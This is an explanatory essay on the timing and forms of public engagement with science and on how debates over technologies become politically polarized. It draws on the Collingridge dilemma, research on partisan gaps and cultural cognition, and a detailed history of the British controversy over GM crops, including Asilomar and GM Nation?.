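# When scientists engage the public: genetically modified organisms, nanotechnology, fracking, geoengineering, and whether the AI risk debate has hardened

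## What counts as early or late engagement, and as a hardened debate

Public engagement with science is an organised two-way exchange between experts or officials and members of the public about a technology or a risk. The idea gained ground in Britain around 2000, after the BSE or "mad cow" crisis and the fight over genetically modified (GM) crops in the 1990s. In 2000, a House of Lords committee concluded that science policy faced a crisis of trust. Rogers-Hayden and Pidgeon (2007), in *Moving engagement "upstream"?*, describe how reformers first asked scientists to hold conversations with the public as well as lecture it, and then asked them to do so "upstream", before anyone had made the main decisions about research, investment and regulation. The reformers hoped that people could still influence those decisions at this stage and opinion would not yet have split into fixed camps.

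Artificial intelligence (AI) now raises the same questions about whether the experts who worry about its risks spoke up in time and whether opinion on those risks has already hardened. Both questions need definitions first, because "early" and "polarized" each have several meanings, and the answer for a given case can depend on which meaning is used.

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, set out the standard version of the timing problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). To avoid a technology's harms, a society has to know what they are and be able to change the technology. Collingridge argued that these two conditions seldom hold at the same time. Early on, the technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its effects to justify changing it. He wrote that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has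 become costly and slow" (reprinted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

Collingridge's own example was the motor car, as Croy (1996) explains in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 it would have been easy to alter the car or the rules for its use, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution, the lead in petrol or the dependence on a fuel that runs out. Today everyone can see those effects, but change is hard. Collingridge called this difficulty entrenchment. Other technologies come to depend on the first, so changing one means changing many. The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* adds a political cause, the interest groups that form around a technology and resist control. Lock-in is the point at which money, law or infrastructure makes the technology's course hard to change.

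Collingridge thought early prediction was hopeless but control was still possible, so he recommended decisions that are easy to correct, where a mistake shows up quickly and costs little to undo. Genus and Stirling complain that later writers cite the dilemma but skip the remedies, such as keeping several technical options open or building many small units instead of a few huge ones. Croy raises the good objection that flexibility costs money, and a developer who cannot foresee any harm cannot tell how much flexibility is worth paying for.

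Croy resolves the dilemma by arguing that knowledge comes by degrees. The electric car was new in 1990, yet its consequences were far easier to forecast than those of the petrol car in 1908. Experience seems to support this. *Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds the dilemma real but far from absolute. A new machine that emits a familiar pollutant poses a familiar problem. The hard cases are new mechanisms of harm, harms that depend on how people and governments respond to an invention, and technologies whose capabilities are diffuse and loosely defined.

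Upstream engagement is one response to the dilemma. It cannot remove ignorance about a technology's future effects, since a panel of citizens in 1908 would have foreseen smog no better than the engineers did. But some of the questions that Rogers-Hayden and Pidgeon quote from its advocates can be answered without a forecast, such as who needs the technology, who owns it and who will be responsible if things go wrong.

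### Early by which clock?

A technology's life has roughly four stages. During research, it exists in laboratories and grant proposals. In first trials, its developers test it in the field or on a few users. Commercial use begins when someone sells it, and mass use begins when whole industries or ordinary households rely on it. Lock-in usually increases with each stage, though a large enough investment can cause it before the first sale. This sequence is a simplification. Rogers-Hayden and Pidgeon warn that the word "upstream" suggests a one-way flow, whereas technology and society keep reshaping each other.

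Engagement can be early or late relative to those stages, to regulation, or to public opinion, and the three do not advance at the same pace. A meeting can come before or after a government settles the rules. The stage of public opinion depends on how many people have heard of the technology and whether they have taken sides.

Public dialogue about nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of billionths of a metre, was early for most of the public but late for manufacturers with products on the market. In 2004 Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering judged the technology still upstream in three senses: the big funding decisions lay ahead, the most radical effects were hypothetical, and the public had barely heard of it. But by the time Rogers-Hayden and Pidgeon wrote, manufacturers were already selling products that they described as nanotechnology.

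Engagement can also be called late based on the state of public opinion alone. In 2003, the British government held GM Nation?, a national debate on GM crops. *Achieving public dialogue*, an Open University course text, reports the common complaint that the debate came too late, partly because people had already taken firm positions for or against.

Even Rogers-Hayden and Pidgeon's working definition combines different measures of earliness. They call for dialogue at an early stage of research and development and "in advance of significant applications or social controversy", but a technology can easily meet one of these conditions and not another. Which measure matters depends on the purpose of the engagement. Engagement meant to change the technology has to happen before the technology is locked in. To keep opinion from splitting by party, it has to happen before the parties take sides,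 which may be years earlier or later.

### Informing, consulting and deliberating

How experts engage the public matters as much as when they do it. In *A Typology of Public Engagement Mechanisms*, Rowe and Frewer (2005) listed more than a hundred named methods, from hotlines to citizens' juries, and sorted them by the direction information flows.

- In communication, it flows from the sponsor to the public, as in a leaflet or a broadcast. The sponsor does not ask for a reply and has no plan for dealing with one.
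- In consultation, it flows from the public to the sponsor, as in an opinion poll. The sponsor collects the views that people already hold.
- In participation, it flows both ways, usually in a group. Members of the public learn about the subject, argue and question, and both they and the sponsors may change their minds.

In everyday words, the three are informing, consulting and deliberating. Rowe and Frewer call all of them engagement. *The use of public engagement for technological innovation* (d'Angelo, Deshpande and colleagues, 2021), a review for the British government, in effect does the same, since it covers both one-way and two-way methods. That definition is too broad for a question about timing. If a lecture or a press interview counts, nearly every technology had early engagement, and the term doesn't help distinguish between cases. On the narrower meaning, publicity and teaching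 do not count, and neither does a poll on its own, because respondents cannot ask questions in return. The broad definition would matter less if there were good evidence on which methods work, but d'Angelo and colleagues found that few engagement exercises had been formally evaluated.

Much one-way communication rests on the deficit model, the assumption that people oppose a technology because they lack knowledge of it and that information will win them over. *Communicating Science Effectively* (2017), a report from the National Academies, the main scientific advisory body in the United States, calls the model wrong. People may already understand what scientists know and still disagree, because they also weigh their own goals, needs and values.

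"Wrong" is slightly too strong for the survey evidence. *Testing the cultural-invariance hypothesis* (Sturgis, Brunton-Smith and colleagues, 2024) used interviews with about 149,000 people in 144 countries and found that those who knew more about science viewed it more favourably in every country except Morocco. But the link was weak. With other characteristics held constant, a person one standard deviation higher in science literacy was about 0.16 of a standard deviation more favourable. The literacy measure was also crude, since one of its three items asked whether the respondent had ever heard of a vaccine.

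Moreover, the survey measured attitudes to science in general, but on contested topics the link between knowledge and positive attitudes can vanish or reverse within particular groups, such as conservatives or religious believers. *Understanding Public Opinion in Debates over Biomedical Research* reports that, on subjects from stem cells to climate change, the best-informed members of different social groups tend to disagree most. This is even worse for the deficit model, since it suggests that more information could widen a divide.

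The deficit model, which blames public opposition on too little knowledge, still persists. *Scientists' deficit perception of the public impedes their behavioral intentions* reports that scientists' top aims in public engagement were informing people and defending science from misinformation, while building trust came near the bottom. Rogers-Hayden and Pidgeon saw a risk that upstream engagement would repeat the model's assumption in a new form, with officials blaming opposition on too little dialogue instead.

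### Controversy, politicization and polarization

A controversy is an open public dispute over a technology, whoever is on each side. The sides need not match political parties. The National Academies describe such disputes as conflicts over beliefs, values and interests more than as a simple need for knowledge.

Politicization is the process by which parties and political leaders take up an issue and attach positions to it. Bolsen and Druckman, in *Competition over the Politicization of Science*, use the term more narrowly, to mean exploiting scientific uncertainty to promote an agenda. Hart, Chinn and Soroka (2020), in *Politicization and Polarization in COVID-19 News Coverage*, count how often politicians appear in news stories. Their measure usefully separates politicization from disagreement, because if politicians unite against a common danger, they will appear often in coverage but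 the parties may still agree. In American press coverage in spring 2020, the parties did not agree. Newspapers mentioned politicians more often than scientists from mid-March, and from the start of that month the language around Democrats differed markedly from the language around Republicans.

Polarization is the division of opinion into opposed camps. Rekker (2021), in *The nature and origins of political polarization over science*, distinguishes two kinds. Divergence is the distance between opinions, regardless of who holds them. Alignment is the degree to which a person's party or ideology determines their opinion. If half a country wants to ban a technology, half wants to subsidise it, and every party splits down the middle, divergence is extreme but alignment is zero. From here on, "polarization" means alignment, since that is what matters for whether an issue has become a party matter.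 *Sources of Ordinary Science Knowledge* plots how worried 1,800 Americans were about various risks in 2014 against their political outlook, and classifies some of the risks as polarized and others as not.

### The partisan gap

The usual measure of alignment is the partisan gap, the difference in percentage points between the shares of two parties' supporters who give the same answer. The gap alone can be misleading, as in the following example of two invented poll questions about a new technology.

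| Invented question | Party A, yes | Party B, yes | Gap | Majorities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should the government test it before sale? | 80% | 60% | 20 points | Both say yes |
| Should the government ban it? | 60% | 40% | 20 points | Opposed |

Most supporters of both parties favor testing, so a politician in either party can vote for it without going against most of the party's own voters. On the ban, the two parties' majorities disagree, so any vote will go against one of them. If the parties are equal in size, 70% of their supporters combined favor testing and 50% favor the ban. A headline could still report "a 20-point partisan divide" on either policy, because the gap between the parties is the same.

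Two parties can have opposed majorities with only a small gap between them, such as 52% against 48%. If many people answer "don't know", the parties might stand at 45% and 25%, which is a 20-point gap without a majority in either party. In a simple random poll with 400 supporters of each party, sampling error alone can shift the gap by about 7 points in either direction, so smaller gaps deserve little weight unless they recur.

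### Four tests of a hardened debate

In a hardened debate, the opposed camps are stable, hold their views firmly, and judge new information by which side it helps. A debate must pass four tests to count as hardened. The debate over climate change in the United States passes all four, so it can serve as an example for each.

In a hardened debate, the gap between groups should be large, with majorities on opposite sides. In the figures Rekker cites, 84% of Democrats and 43% of Republicans accept that human activity causes climate change, a gap of 41 points with only the Democrats above half.

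The gap between parties should also keep its direction. If one party's supporters are more worried in one survey and less worried in the next, or if the order flips with the wording of the question, people have not yet learned which view belongs to their side. The American gap on climate has kept its direction and widened sharply since the start of the century.

A gap in opinion can be stable even when people hold their opinions loosely, so separate evidence is needed to show that opinions are firm. Researchers can get it by interviewing the same people repeatedly, or by presenting new arguments in experiments and recording who changes their mind. GM Nation? offers an example of firm opinion, since many people who came to its open meetings had settled their position beforehand. But firm opinions can still shift. In one experiment that Rekker describes, participants read that a new technology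 had made limits on carbon dioxide unnecessary. Right-leaning participants then gave more credit to the evidence for man-made climate change, and left-leaning participants gave it less. Both groups responded to what the evidence would mean for their side, which psychologists call identity-protective cognition.

The last criterion for a hardened debate is that party leaders have taken fixed and opposite sides. An elite cue is a signal from a party leader or other trusted figure that tells supporters what position to take. *A Rare Moment of Cross-Partisan Consensus*, a study of Canada's response to COVID-19, reviews evidence that these cues matter most on new and difficult issues, where people depend on the news media for information. It attributes the American split over climate science to divided leaders and argues that polarization can be avoided only when leaders signal that they agree.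 A single speech is weak evidence that a party has taken a fixed side. The evidence is better when the party's leading figures take the same position and keep it from one election to the next.

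## Three views of whether timing matters

Scholars disagree about why debate hardens over some technologies but not most. Advocates of upstream engagement think early public discussion helps prevent it. Sceptics reply that hardly anyone will discuss a technology they have never heard of, and that trying to start a discussion may provoke the quarrel its organisers hoped to prevent. Other researchers, many of them psychologists and political scientists, think when public discussion begins matters much less than who takes up the issue and on which side.

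### Early engagement as prevention

The case for engaging the public early comes mainly from *See-through Science* (Wilsdon and Willis, 2004), a pamphlet from the London think tank Demos. Wilsdon and Willis welcomed the shift from lecturing the public to talking with them, but complained that officials kept narrowing the discussion to whether a technology was safe. They wanted people to be able to ask why this technology was needed and not another, who would own it, and who would benefit, early enough for the answers to change the research.

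This view rests on a theory of where conflict comes from, for which Wilsdon and Willis draw on Lancaster University research comparing public attitudes to GM and to information technology. Policy-makers tended to ask what the risks were. Members of the public asked that too, but they also wanted to know what nobody had foreseen, who would take responsibility for surprises and whether those people deserved trust. A safety test addresses only known risks, so it can't settle a worry about a few companies controlling seed supplies. By the time people with such worries get them onto the agenda, firms and ministries have already committed themselves, and the only course left is opposition. The pamphlet's main complaint about GM Nation? was that it came after these commitments.

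The pamphlet's best example of success is human embryology. In Britain the Warnock Committee considered the ethics of the field in the 1980s, and later public bodies continued the discussion as the science advanced. Wilsdon and Willis report a widespread feeling that this process "worked" where the one on GM "failed", and they give the early start as one reason. The comparison is suggestive, but the early start may have had little to do with the difference. Embryo research offered treatment to patients who wanted it, while shoppers saw little benefit to themselves in GM food.

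By 2004 the hope that early debate could prevent polarisation had reached official documents. The Royal Society's nanotechnology report asked for a debate "before deeply entrenched or polarised positions appear". Nick Pidgeon sat on the group that wrote it, and three years later he and Rogers-Hayden included a similar condition in their definition of upstream engagement. The British government's ten-year science strategy also promised upstream debate, on the grounds that public scepticism might otherwise hold back technologies that were ready to exploit.

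*Experts Alone Can't Handle AI* (Scheufele, Brossard and Newman, 2023) extends the argument to AI. The three communication scholars, all at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, wrote that societies have "a finite window of opportunity" for good-faith debate and cooperation on regulation. In 2022 their research group surveyed almost 2,200 researchers who publish on AI, and three-quarters did not think society was prepared for its effects. In the group's 2020 survey of American adults, about 65% said the public should have a say in how society applies science and technology, and only 28% agreed that scientists should be able to do research without consulting the public.

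The essay cites the Asilomar conference of 1975 as a precedent. Scientists met in California, with almost no public involvement, to decide the future of recombinant DNA research, the transfer of genes from one organism to another. Scheufele, Brossard and Newman think a broader meeting would probably have discussed cost and access as well as safety, and that this might have made today's gene-editing treatments for sickle cell disease affordable. That attributes a lot to who attended one meeting, given the fifty years of later decisions about patents, insurance and drug prices.

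The essay sets no date for the window to close. It warns that AI may produce dilemmas faster than democracies can work through them, and it does not mention political parties taking sides. It therefore gives a reason to hurry, but only weak support for the idea that engagement in 2023 would have kept opinion from splitting.

### Better decisions or less conflict

Advocates claim that early engagement leads to better decisions about a technology and that it averts conflict. These two claims are easy to confuse, and Wilsdon and Willis help to separate them by sorting the motives for engagement into three kinds. Organisers with a normative motive think that consulting people is right in a democracy. Those with an instrumental motive want something for themselves, such as trust in a ministry or acceptance of a product. Those with a substantive motive want to make a better decision. The wish to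 avert conflict is usually instrumental, whereas Wilsdon and Willis insist on the substantive motive.

Some advocates of early engagement reject the aim of averting conflict. *See-through Science* warns that "controversy is not about to disappear" and calls consensus a myth. A year later, in openDemocracy's *Small talk*, Wilsdon objected to officials who treated engagement as a "prophylactic", something to do early and then stop worrying about. Jason Delborne favours talking to communities and environmental groups before research begins. In Scientific American's *Can Scientists Convince the Public to Accept CRISPR and Gene Drives?*, he expects early dialogue only to help make innovation more democratic, not to end political and social conflict.

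The two aims can even conflict. Wilsdon and Willis borrow a distinction from Andy Stirling, a British scholar of science policy, between engagement that opens up a debate and engagement that closes it down. Opening up means exposing differences and questioning assumptions that experts would have left alone. Done well, it could produce more open argument than before. A clever publicity campaign might instead keep everyone calm while a government makes a bad decision.

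An organisation that cares mainly about decisions will time its engagement around them. *Knowing when to talk?* (2021) describes how staff at the BBSRC, which funds British research in biology, prepared to consult people about editing plant genomes. Before going ahead, they worked through a decision tree to check that the council had not yet decided how to support the field.

Polling on party divisions therefore tests only one of the claims, that early engagement can keep a debate from hardening. If a debate hardens despite early engagement, that weakens the claim, but the engagement may still have improved the rules or the research.

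### Engagement as idle or harmful

Lord Taverne, a Liberal Democrat peer who chaired the pressure group Sense about Science, objected to upstream engagement on principle. In a November 2004 letter to *Nature*, quoted by Wilsdon, he complained of a fashionable demand by sociologists to involve the public in setting research priorities. He wrote that science is no more democratic than art: "You do not decide by referendum whether the Earth goes round the Sun."

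Wilsdon called this a straw man. He said nobody was proposing votes in the laboratory or lay members on every funding committee, and that he was at least as interested in getting scientists to reflect on the social side of their own work. He is right that nobody was proposing a referendum. But Taverne had also objected to public influence over priorities, which Wilsdon and Willis did want. Although no experiment can settle whether public money should go to flexible television screens or to water filters, Wilsdon's reply does not show that the public would choose well.

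It also doesn't settle who would speak for the public. In the comments on *Uncertainties about public engagement*, a post by the physicist Richard Jones on the blog Soft Machines, one reader called the whole movement "a power grab by a self-selected elite". Jones answered that politics has a proper place in science because taxpayers fund so much of it. His own doubt was that young people at a public meeting might ask for nanotechnology that cleans up the environment or ends poverty, but then spend their money on iPods and personal care products, and industry would respond to their spending. A Demos author conceded the point, and added that their project had spent six months looking for a company willing to discuss nanotechnology in public and had not found one.

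Taverne feared that engagement would have too much influence, but critics more often say it has almost none because so few people take part. *Modern Citizenship or Policy Dead End?* (Scheufele, 2011) describes the Danish consensus conference, the model for many later exercises. The organisers invite about 2,000 randomly selected citizens to apply, then choose 14 to 16 from those who do. However carefully the organisers balance the panel by age and occupation, it cannot represent the opinions of a country, because its members chose to apply. Advocates can fairly answer that a panel is meant to find good questions, and that a poll is better for measuring percentages. But that answer doesn't help if the aim is to prevent polarisation, because a panel of 16 cannot keep millions of other people from splitting into camps.

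Most of those millions are not paying attention. In survey data that Scheufele cites, 81% of Americans considered themselves not well informed about nanotechnology. Their scores on tests of knowledge about it had barely changed since 2004, although Congress had ordered regular public discussions of the subject in 2003 and shops were selling more than 1,000 products that used it. A deliberative poll, which surveys a random sample and invites its members to a weekend of discussion, selects participants better than the Danish method does, but it still reaches only the people who attend.

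In 2011, Scheufele concluded that public meetings had mostly fallen short of their promise and had sometimes done harm. He was criticizing small meetings, and he wanted a lasting infrastructure for balanced debate in the media and in everyday conversation. That position is consistent with what he wrote about the finite window twelve years later.

John (2026), in *CRISPR, APGAR and Cancer Screening*, argues that even a well-chosen panel would find it very hard to deliberate well about a new technology, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR, because facts and values are so entangled in it. John proposes that the public start with duller subjects, such as cancer screening or the Apgar score (a quick check of a newborn's health), and then apply the results to the contested cases. People assessing a screening programme can compare a known rate of false alarms with a known number of tumours found,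 but nobody can yet make such a comparison for a technology without a track record. However, Wilsdon reports that the members of Britain's Nanojury produced sensible recommendations even though they began by knowing nothing about nanotechnology.

The fear that engagement will backfire is about the publicity it brings. People who have never heard of a technology have no position to defend. A public event gives campaigners, companies and politicians a chance to state theirs, and a casual listener may learn who supports or opposes the technology before learning what it does. Listeners can also take the scientists who speak as a sign of who is on which side. *Scientific risk communication about controversial issues influences public perceptions* (2018) notes that most Americans encounter scientists only through the media, so their impressions are likely to be superficial. It reports that speaking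 about a contested risk affects how people perceive scientists' politics and credibility. Kahan's experiment on nanotechnology, in which balanced information divided people according to their values, is the best-known evidence that such divisions can form over an unfamiliar subject.

Sceptics argue both that engagement exercises go unnoticed and that they polarize people, but an exercise that nobody notices can't polarize anyone. Both claims can be true only if the meetings involve a few dozen people and everyone else hears news of a quarrel.

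### How a risk becomes a mark of loyalty

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, points out in *What is the "science of science communication"?* (2015) that artificial sweeteners, medical X-rays and the magnetic fields around power lines have not split Americans along political lines, and that such issues vastly outnumber the divisive ones. People do not understand these issues any better than the divisive ones. About half of Americans believe that antibiotics kill viruses, yet they go to the doctor when they are ill and take what the doctor prescribes. People rely on knowing whom to believe, and they judge that best among people who share their outlook. This usually does no harm, because every large social group has members who know the science and pass it on, so the groups reach the same answer.

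Suppose a company begins selling a new food preservative. Hardly anyone has a view on it, and most people would accept whatever their doctor told them. Then a well-known politician calls for a ban, and a rival attacks the ban as government meddling. Both have given an elite cue. Their supporters cannot judge the toxicology, but they can easily tell which politician is on their side. Reporters cover the quarrel because it makes a better story than the toxicology, so more people first hear of the preservative as a dispute between parties.

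Next, the question comes up among friends and relatives. A person who disagrees with them about the preservative now risks irritating them, while being factually wrong about it does that person almost no harm, because one citizen's opinion will not change the regulations. So people find reasons to trust the evidence that suits their group and doubt the rest. A position on the preservative has become what Kahan calls a badge of loyalty, and the habit of trusting one's own group, which served people well on X-rays, now leads the two groups to opposite conclusions.

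Kahan and colleagues tested the part of this process that concerns trust in experts. They showed a national sample of more than 1,300 American adults the profiles of scientists with excellent degrees and university posts. For each scientist, half the participants read a book excerpt that described a risk as high, and the other half read one in which the same scientist described it as low. The excerpts covered climate change, nuclear waste and the carrying of concealed handguns. Participants were much more likely to count the scientist as an expert when the excerpt agreed with the prevailing view in their own cultural group. These issues were already divisive, so the experiment shows how people judge experts after positions have become tied to group identity, not how those ties form. Still, it suggests that sending in better-qualified speakers may not calm a hardened debate. Cultural Cognition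 Project's *A fragment*, a note from Kahan's research group, similarly concludes that once positions are tied to identity, making the science clearer or spreading it more widely will not undo the division.

Cultural cognition and elite cues are separate theories, though they often predict the same thing. Cultural cognition attributes people's views of a risk to their values, so those who prize free enterprise are readier to doubt a risk that seems to call for regulation. The theory of elite cues attributes those views to what leaders say. The predictions would differ if a party's leaders reversed their position, because supporters who follow cues should reverse too, while supporters guided by their values should resist. In the United States, values and party overlap so much that researchers can rarely tell from surveys alone which is at work. *The Evolving Field of Risk Communication* (2020)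 reports a related criticism, that cultural cognition never clearly defines culture and mixes it up with values, worldviews and political ideology. If "culture" is largely ideology, a correlation between culture and fear of a risk explains less than it seems to.

Kahan thinks the process starts partly by chance. As science discovers more and a free society contains more groups, findings will more often happen to offend one of them. Some people also start conflicts on purpose. The Cultural Cognition Project (2013) calls those who profit from keeping a scientific question divisive "conflict entrepreneurs", and says careless communicators unintentionally help them.

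Timing still matters somewhat in this theory, because it is easier to keep a subject from becoming a partisan badge than to reverse that later. But this requires keeping party signals away from the subject, and an early public meeting could easily introduce them, so the setting matters more than the date. In the Cultural Cognition Project's example, a mother listens as a partisan when partisans on television discuss the HPV vaccine, but as a parent when her daughter's paediatrician explains it.

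Kahan's most useful case is one of late engagement. Four counties in southeast Florida adopted a joint climate plan with more than 100 measures, after a process in which businesses and homeowners' associations visibly took part. Officials asked residents what the region should do about its practical needs, not whether humans were warming the planet. Climate change had long been a partisan issue by then, and residents were as divided over its cause as other Americans. This is only one region, but engagement there helped produce a decision, with no sign that it reduced polarization.

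### What evaluations of engagement can show

The argument would be easier to settle if more people had measured what engagement does. *What we know about effective public engagement on CRISPR and beyond* (Scheufele, Krause and colleagues, 2021) reviewed the field after many scientists had called for a broad public debate on gene editing. It found that the groups making these calls had little understanding of what the engagement was for, what systematic evaluations show about the different methods, or how to connect the results to policy. Hamilton (2021) gives an example in *Human genome editing requires difficult conversations between science and society*, the university's account of the review. Many scientists wanted to avoid another fight like the one over GM crops, yet some of them began with the same method used in that fight, explaining the science to people.

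People can't agree on how to measure the success of public engagement unless they agree on its purpose. *Public engagement*, a study of university faculty, uses a framework from Scheufele and colleagues that distinguishes seven goals. One is to avoid controversy and win acceptance for a technology. The study calls this ethically troubling because an organiser who plays down risks to avoid conflict also undermines the deliberation. Another goal is to build democratic capacity. A meeting that ended in a loud, well-informed argument would fail to meet the first goal but might do fairly well on the second.

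The audiences create a further difficulty. Hamilton reports that most science engagement events have low turnout and attract a highly selective public. In European Science-Media Hub's *Interview with Prof Dietram A. Scheufele* (2026), Scheufele still called reaching people "beyond the proverbial choir" the hardest challenge. In *Engaging the Public at a Science Festival*, Rose, Korzekwa and colleagues (2017) evaluated a panel on human gene editing in Wisconsin and found that it raised participants' understanding. They also say that sound research on the reach and impact of engagement lags behind the practice. An evaluation like theirs can show how an event affected the people who came, but not whether a state or a country will later divide by party.

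Few studies show that engagement prevents polarization. The sceptics also lack evidence, because few studies show that real engagement exercises, as opposed to texts in an experiment, have caused it.

### Observations that would separate the views

Comparing technologies that had early engagement with those that did not is not enough, because the behaviour of party leaders may differ too. Only two of the four combinations of timing and party leaders' behaviour help to separate the effect of timing from the effect of who takes sides.

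| Engagement | Party leaders | Expected if timing matters most | Expected if leaders matter most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Silent or agreed | Opinion stays open | Opinion stays open |
| Early | Opposed | Opinion mostly stays open | Debate hardens |
| Late or none | Silent or agreed | Debate tends to harden | Opinion stays open |
| Late or none | Opposed | Debate hardens | Debate hardens |

The informative cases are those where engagement came early but leaders split anyway, and those where nobody consulted the public but the parties didn't take up the issue. If engagement has no effect, technologies with and without it should turn out alike when leaders treat them alike. Many people could hold this view and also think that leaders matter most. If engagement backfires, the technologies that had it should turn out worse.

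Advocates could answer that early engagement works by keeping leaders from splitting. Testing this requires knowing the order of events, ideally from interviews with the same people over several years. If a partisan gap opens only after leaders take opposite positions, that suggests the public is following elite cues. If the gap was there earlier, the leaders may have been following their voters. And if people who saw coverage of a public dialogue divide before any politician has spoken, the sceptics' fear of publicity seems justified.

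Experts also choose which technologies to discuss early, and may well choose those they expect to cause trouble. Early engagement would then be associated with conflict even if it did some good. Researchers could avoid this problem by inviting randomly chosen people to deliberate and following both those they invited and those they did not, but such an experiment would still not capture how news coverage of the event affected the wider public.

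Finally, a fair test needs a definition of engagement set in advance. In 1994 the Science Museum and the BBSRC held a three-day consensus conference on plant biotechnology in London, where a panel of ordinary citizens questioned experts before an audience of more than 300. People often cite it as Britain's first attempt at upstream engagement, and the fight over GM crops followed within a few years. Wilsdon and Willis explain that the conference had no clear way to influence policy, and they quote a commentator who placed it in "a political cul-de-sac". They may well be right, but if every failure is put down to the wrong kind of engagement, the claim that engagement prevents conflict can never be proved wrong. A fair test would count every exercise that meets the definition of upstream engagement and record separately whether anyone with power was listening.

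## Genetically modified organisms: early expert debate, late public debate

Much of the case for engaging the public early rests on the experience with GM crops. Scientists debated the dangers of moving genes between organisms about twenty years before the first GM foods went on sale. Britain held its main public debate on the crops in 2003, after campaigners had attacked trial fields.

### Asilomar and the first rules

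In July 1974 a group of American biologists led by Paul Berg of Stanford University asked colleagues around the world to pause certain experiments with recombinant DNA. In February 1975 about 140 people, nearly all of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how the work could resume. They agreed to match precautions to the estimated danger. Low-risk experiments could go ahead with ordinary care, riskier ones would need sealed laboratories or microbes too weak to survive outside the laboratory, and a few would have to wait. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned this scheme into rules for the research it funded.

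Asilomar's organisers limited the meeting to laboratory safety, so it did not address who would own modified plants or whether shoppers would want to eat them. The meeting came very early in the technology's development, but it was a discussion among experts rather than public engagement.

Ordinary people did get a say in one American city. In 1976 the council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked Harvard and MIT to pause some of the experiments, and a board of local residents spent months questioning experts before recommending that the work go ahead with extra safeguards. But the board was judging laboratories in its own city, and GM food was still years away.

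Some scientists already had large ambitions for the technology. In *From Bio to Nano*, Kearnes, Grove-White and colleagues interviewed people who had worked on GM crops and their regulation in Britain and Europe before 1999. One, formerly chief bioscientist at Zeneca, remembered a lecture in the early 1970s predicting that the chemical industry would end by the turn of the millennium. Kearnes and colleagues argue that visions like this shape research but are largely shielded from outside debate.

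European regulators also acted early, adopting rules in 1990 for judging the risks of releasing GM organisms, before there were any products to assess. In Britain an advisory committee of experts examined each crop separately for harm to health or the environment. Its former chairman told the interviewers that one insect-resistant variety of oilseed rape, grown on a small share of the land, might hardly affect birds, but the effect would be enormous if every farmer grew such crops. Nobody, he said, was responsible for assessing the combined effect. The committee also had no remit to consider corporate control of the food supply or the loss of consumer choice. Kearnes and colleagues think people with these worries ended up arguing about safety because officials would discuss nothing else. These are critics judging the system in hindsight, but their account does show that early rules can still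 leave out the issues people later fight about.

### Modified food reaches Europe

American farmers took up GM crops in the mid-1990s. The first GM foods in British shops, a tomato paste and a cheese, caused little controversy, according to the Open University course. Concern grew after American and Canadian soya began arriving in Europe with GM and conventional beans mixed.

*Difficulties in evaluating public engagement initiatives* (Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues, 2005) describes what happened next. Campaigners objected that the soya, shipped by the American company Monsanto, was unlabelled, and retailers took the tomato paste off their shelves. In 1998 and 1999 scientists quarrelled in public over whether GM potatoes were safe, and the European Union's Eurobarometer surveys suggested that opposition was reaching a peak in many countries. Britain began farm-scale trials in 1998 to measure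 how GM crops affected wildlife, and protesters tried to destroy the trials.

The European Union approved no new GM crops between late 1998 and 2004. In the 2010 Eurobarometer, opponents of GM food still outnumbered supporters by about three to one.

Levidow (2022) notes that many European state bodies sponsored participatory exercises on GM crops. London's consensus conference took place in 1994, before most GM food arrived. A fair criticism of Britain is that consultation with any prospect of changing policy came late.

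### How GM Nation? worked

The idea for a national debate came from the Agriculture and Environment Biotechnology Commission, which the government had set up to advise on the social side of GM farming. In a 2001 report, the commission said policy should "expose, respect and embrace" differences of view. Ministers agreed to a debate in July 2002. In the terms of reference, they asked the organisers to avoid, as far as possible, the polarization that had marked the subject so far, in effect admitting that the sides had already formed. Chris Lamb, director of the John Innes Centre, a plant research institute, welcomed the debate but complained to the Science Media Centre that "a relatively few strident voices" had dominated the argument for too long.

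Preparation for the public debate began in November 2002 with nine workshops of 16 to 20 people, eight of them for citizens with no previous involvement. The workshop discussions supplied the questions for the later stages. The main debate ran for six weeks, from 3 June to 18 July 2003, on a budget of £500,000. Separate reviews examined the science and the economics.

Anyone could attend the open meetings. Six large ones drew about 1,000 people in all. Local councils and other organisations hosted about 40 more meetings, and voluntary groups organised over 600. The contractors estimated total attendance at 20,000, while a New Scientist article reprinted in GMWatch's *UK public strongly rejects GM foods* put it at 8,000 or more.

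The organisers also sent out about 70,000 feedback forms and received 36,557 back, roughly half on paper and half through the website. Only 23% of respondents had been to a meeting.

The organisers knew that open meetings would attract people with strong opinions, so they also recruited 77 members of the public to reflect the population. The recruits met in ten small groups, spent two weeks looking into GM for themselves and keeping diaries, and then met again. They filled in the same questionnaire at both meetings.

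### The findings and the evaluation

The feedback forms were overwhelmingly hostile to GM. GMWatch's *Most Britons 'oppose GM crops'* (2003), a page from a group that campaigns against GM crops, reproduces the official analysis. More than half of respondents (54%) said it would never be acceptable to grow GM crops in Britain. Another 18% would accept them only if there was no risk of contaminating other crops, and 2% would accept them in any circumstances. Only 8% were happy with the idea of eating GM food. The only question without a majority against GM was about medical uses of non-food crops; 23% saw a benefit, 41% did not and 35% were unsure.

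The 77 people in the small groups had much less definite views at first. After two weeks they were more willing to accept some benefits, especially in medicine and for poor countries, but they worried more about every major risk. They wanted delay and more testing, whereas just over half of the active participants wanted a permanent ban. One of the organisers' main conclusions, drawn from these groups, was that attitudes harden as people engage more with GM.

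The evidence for that conclusion, which would support the fear that engagement backfires, is thin. The groups did their reading during a national row, and according to the New Scientist article, much of what they read came from interested parties. No matching group answered the questionnaire twice without studying the subject. Still, the result fits poorly with the deficit model, since two weeks of learning did not make people keener on GM crops.

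Rowe and colleagues, the official evaluators, also compared the participants with the wider public by commissioning the polling company MORI to put the feedback form's questions to a representative sample of Britons. *Perceptions and Public Policy* (Pidgeon, 2004) gives the sample as 1,363 people. The evaluators found that participants were not very representative and tended to be more negative about GM food than the public was. According to the Open University course, an earlier report by the same team concluded that outright opposition in Britain was probably lower than the findings of GM Nation? indicated.

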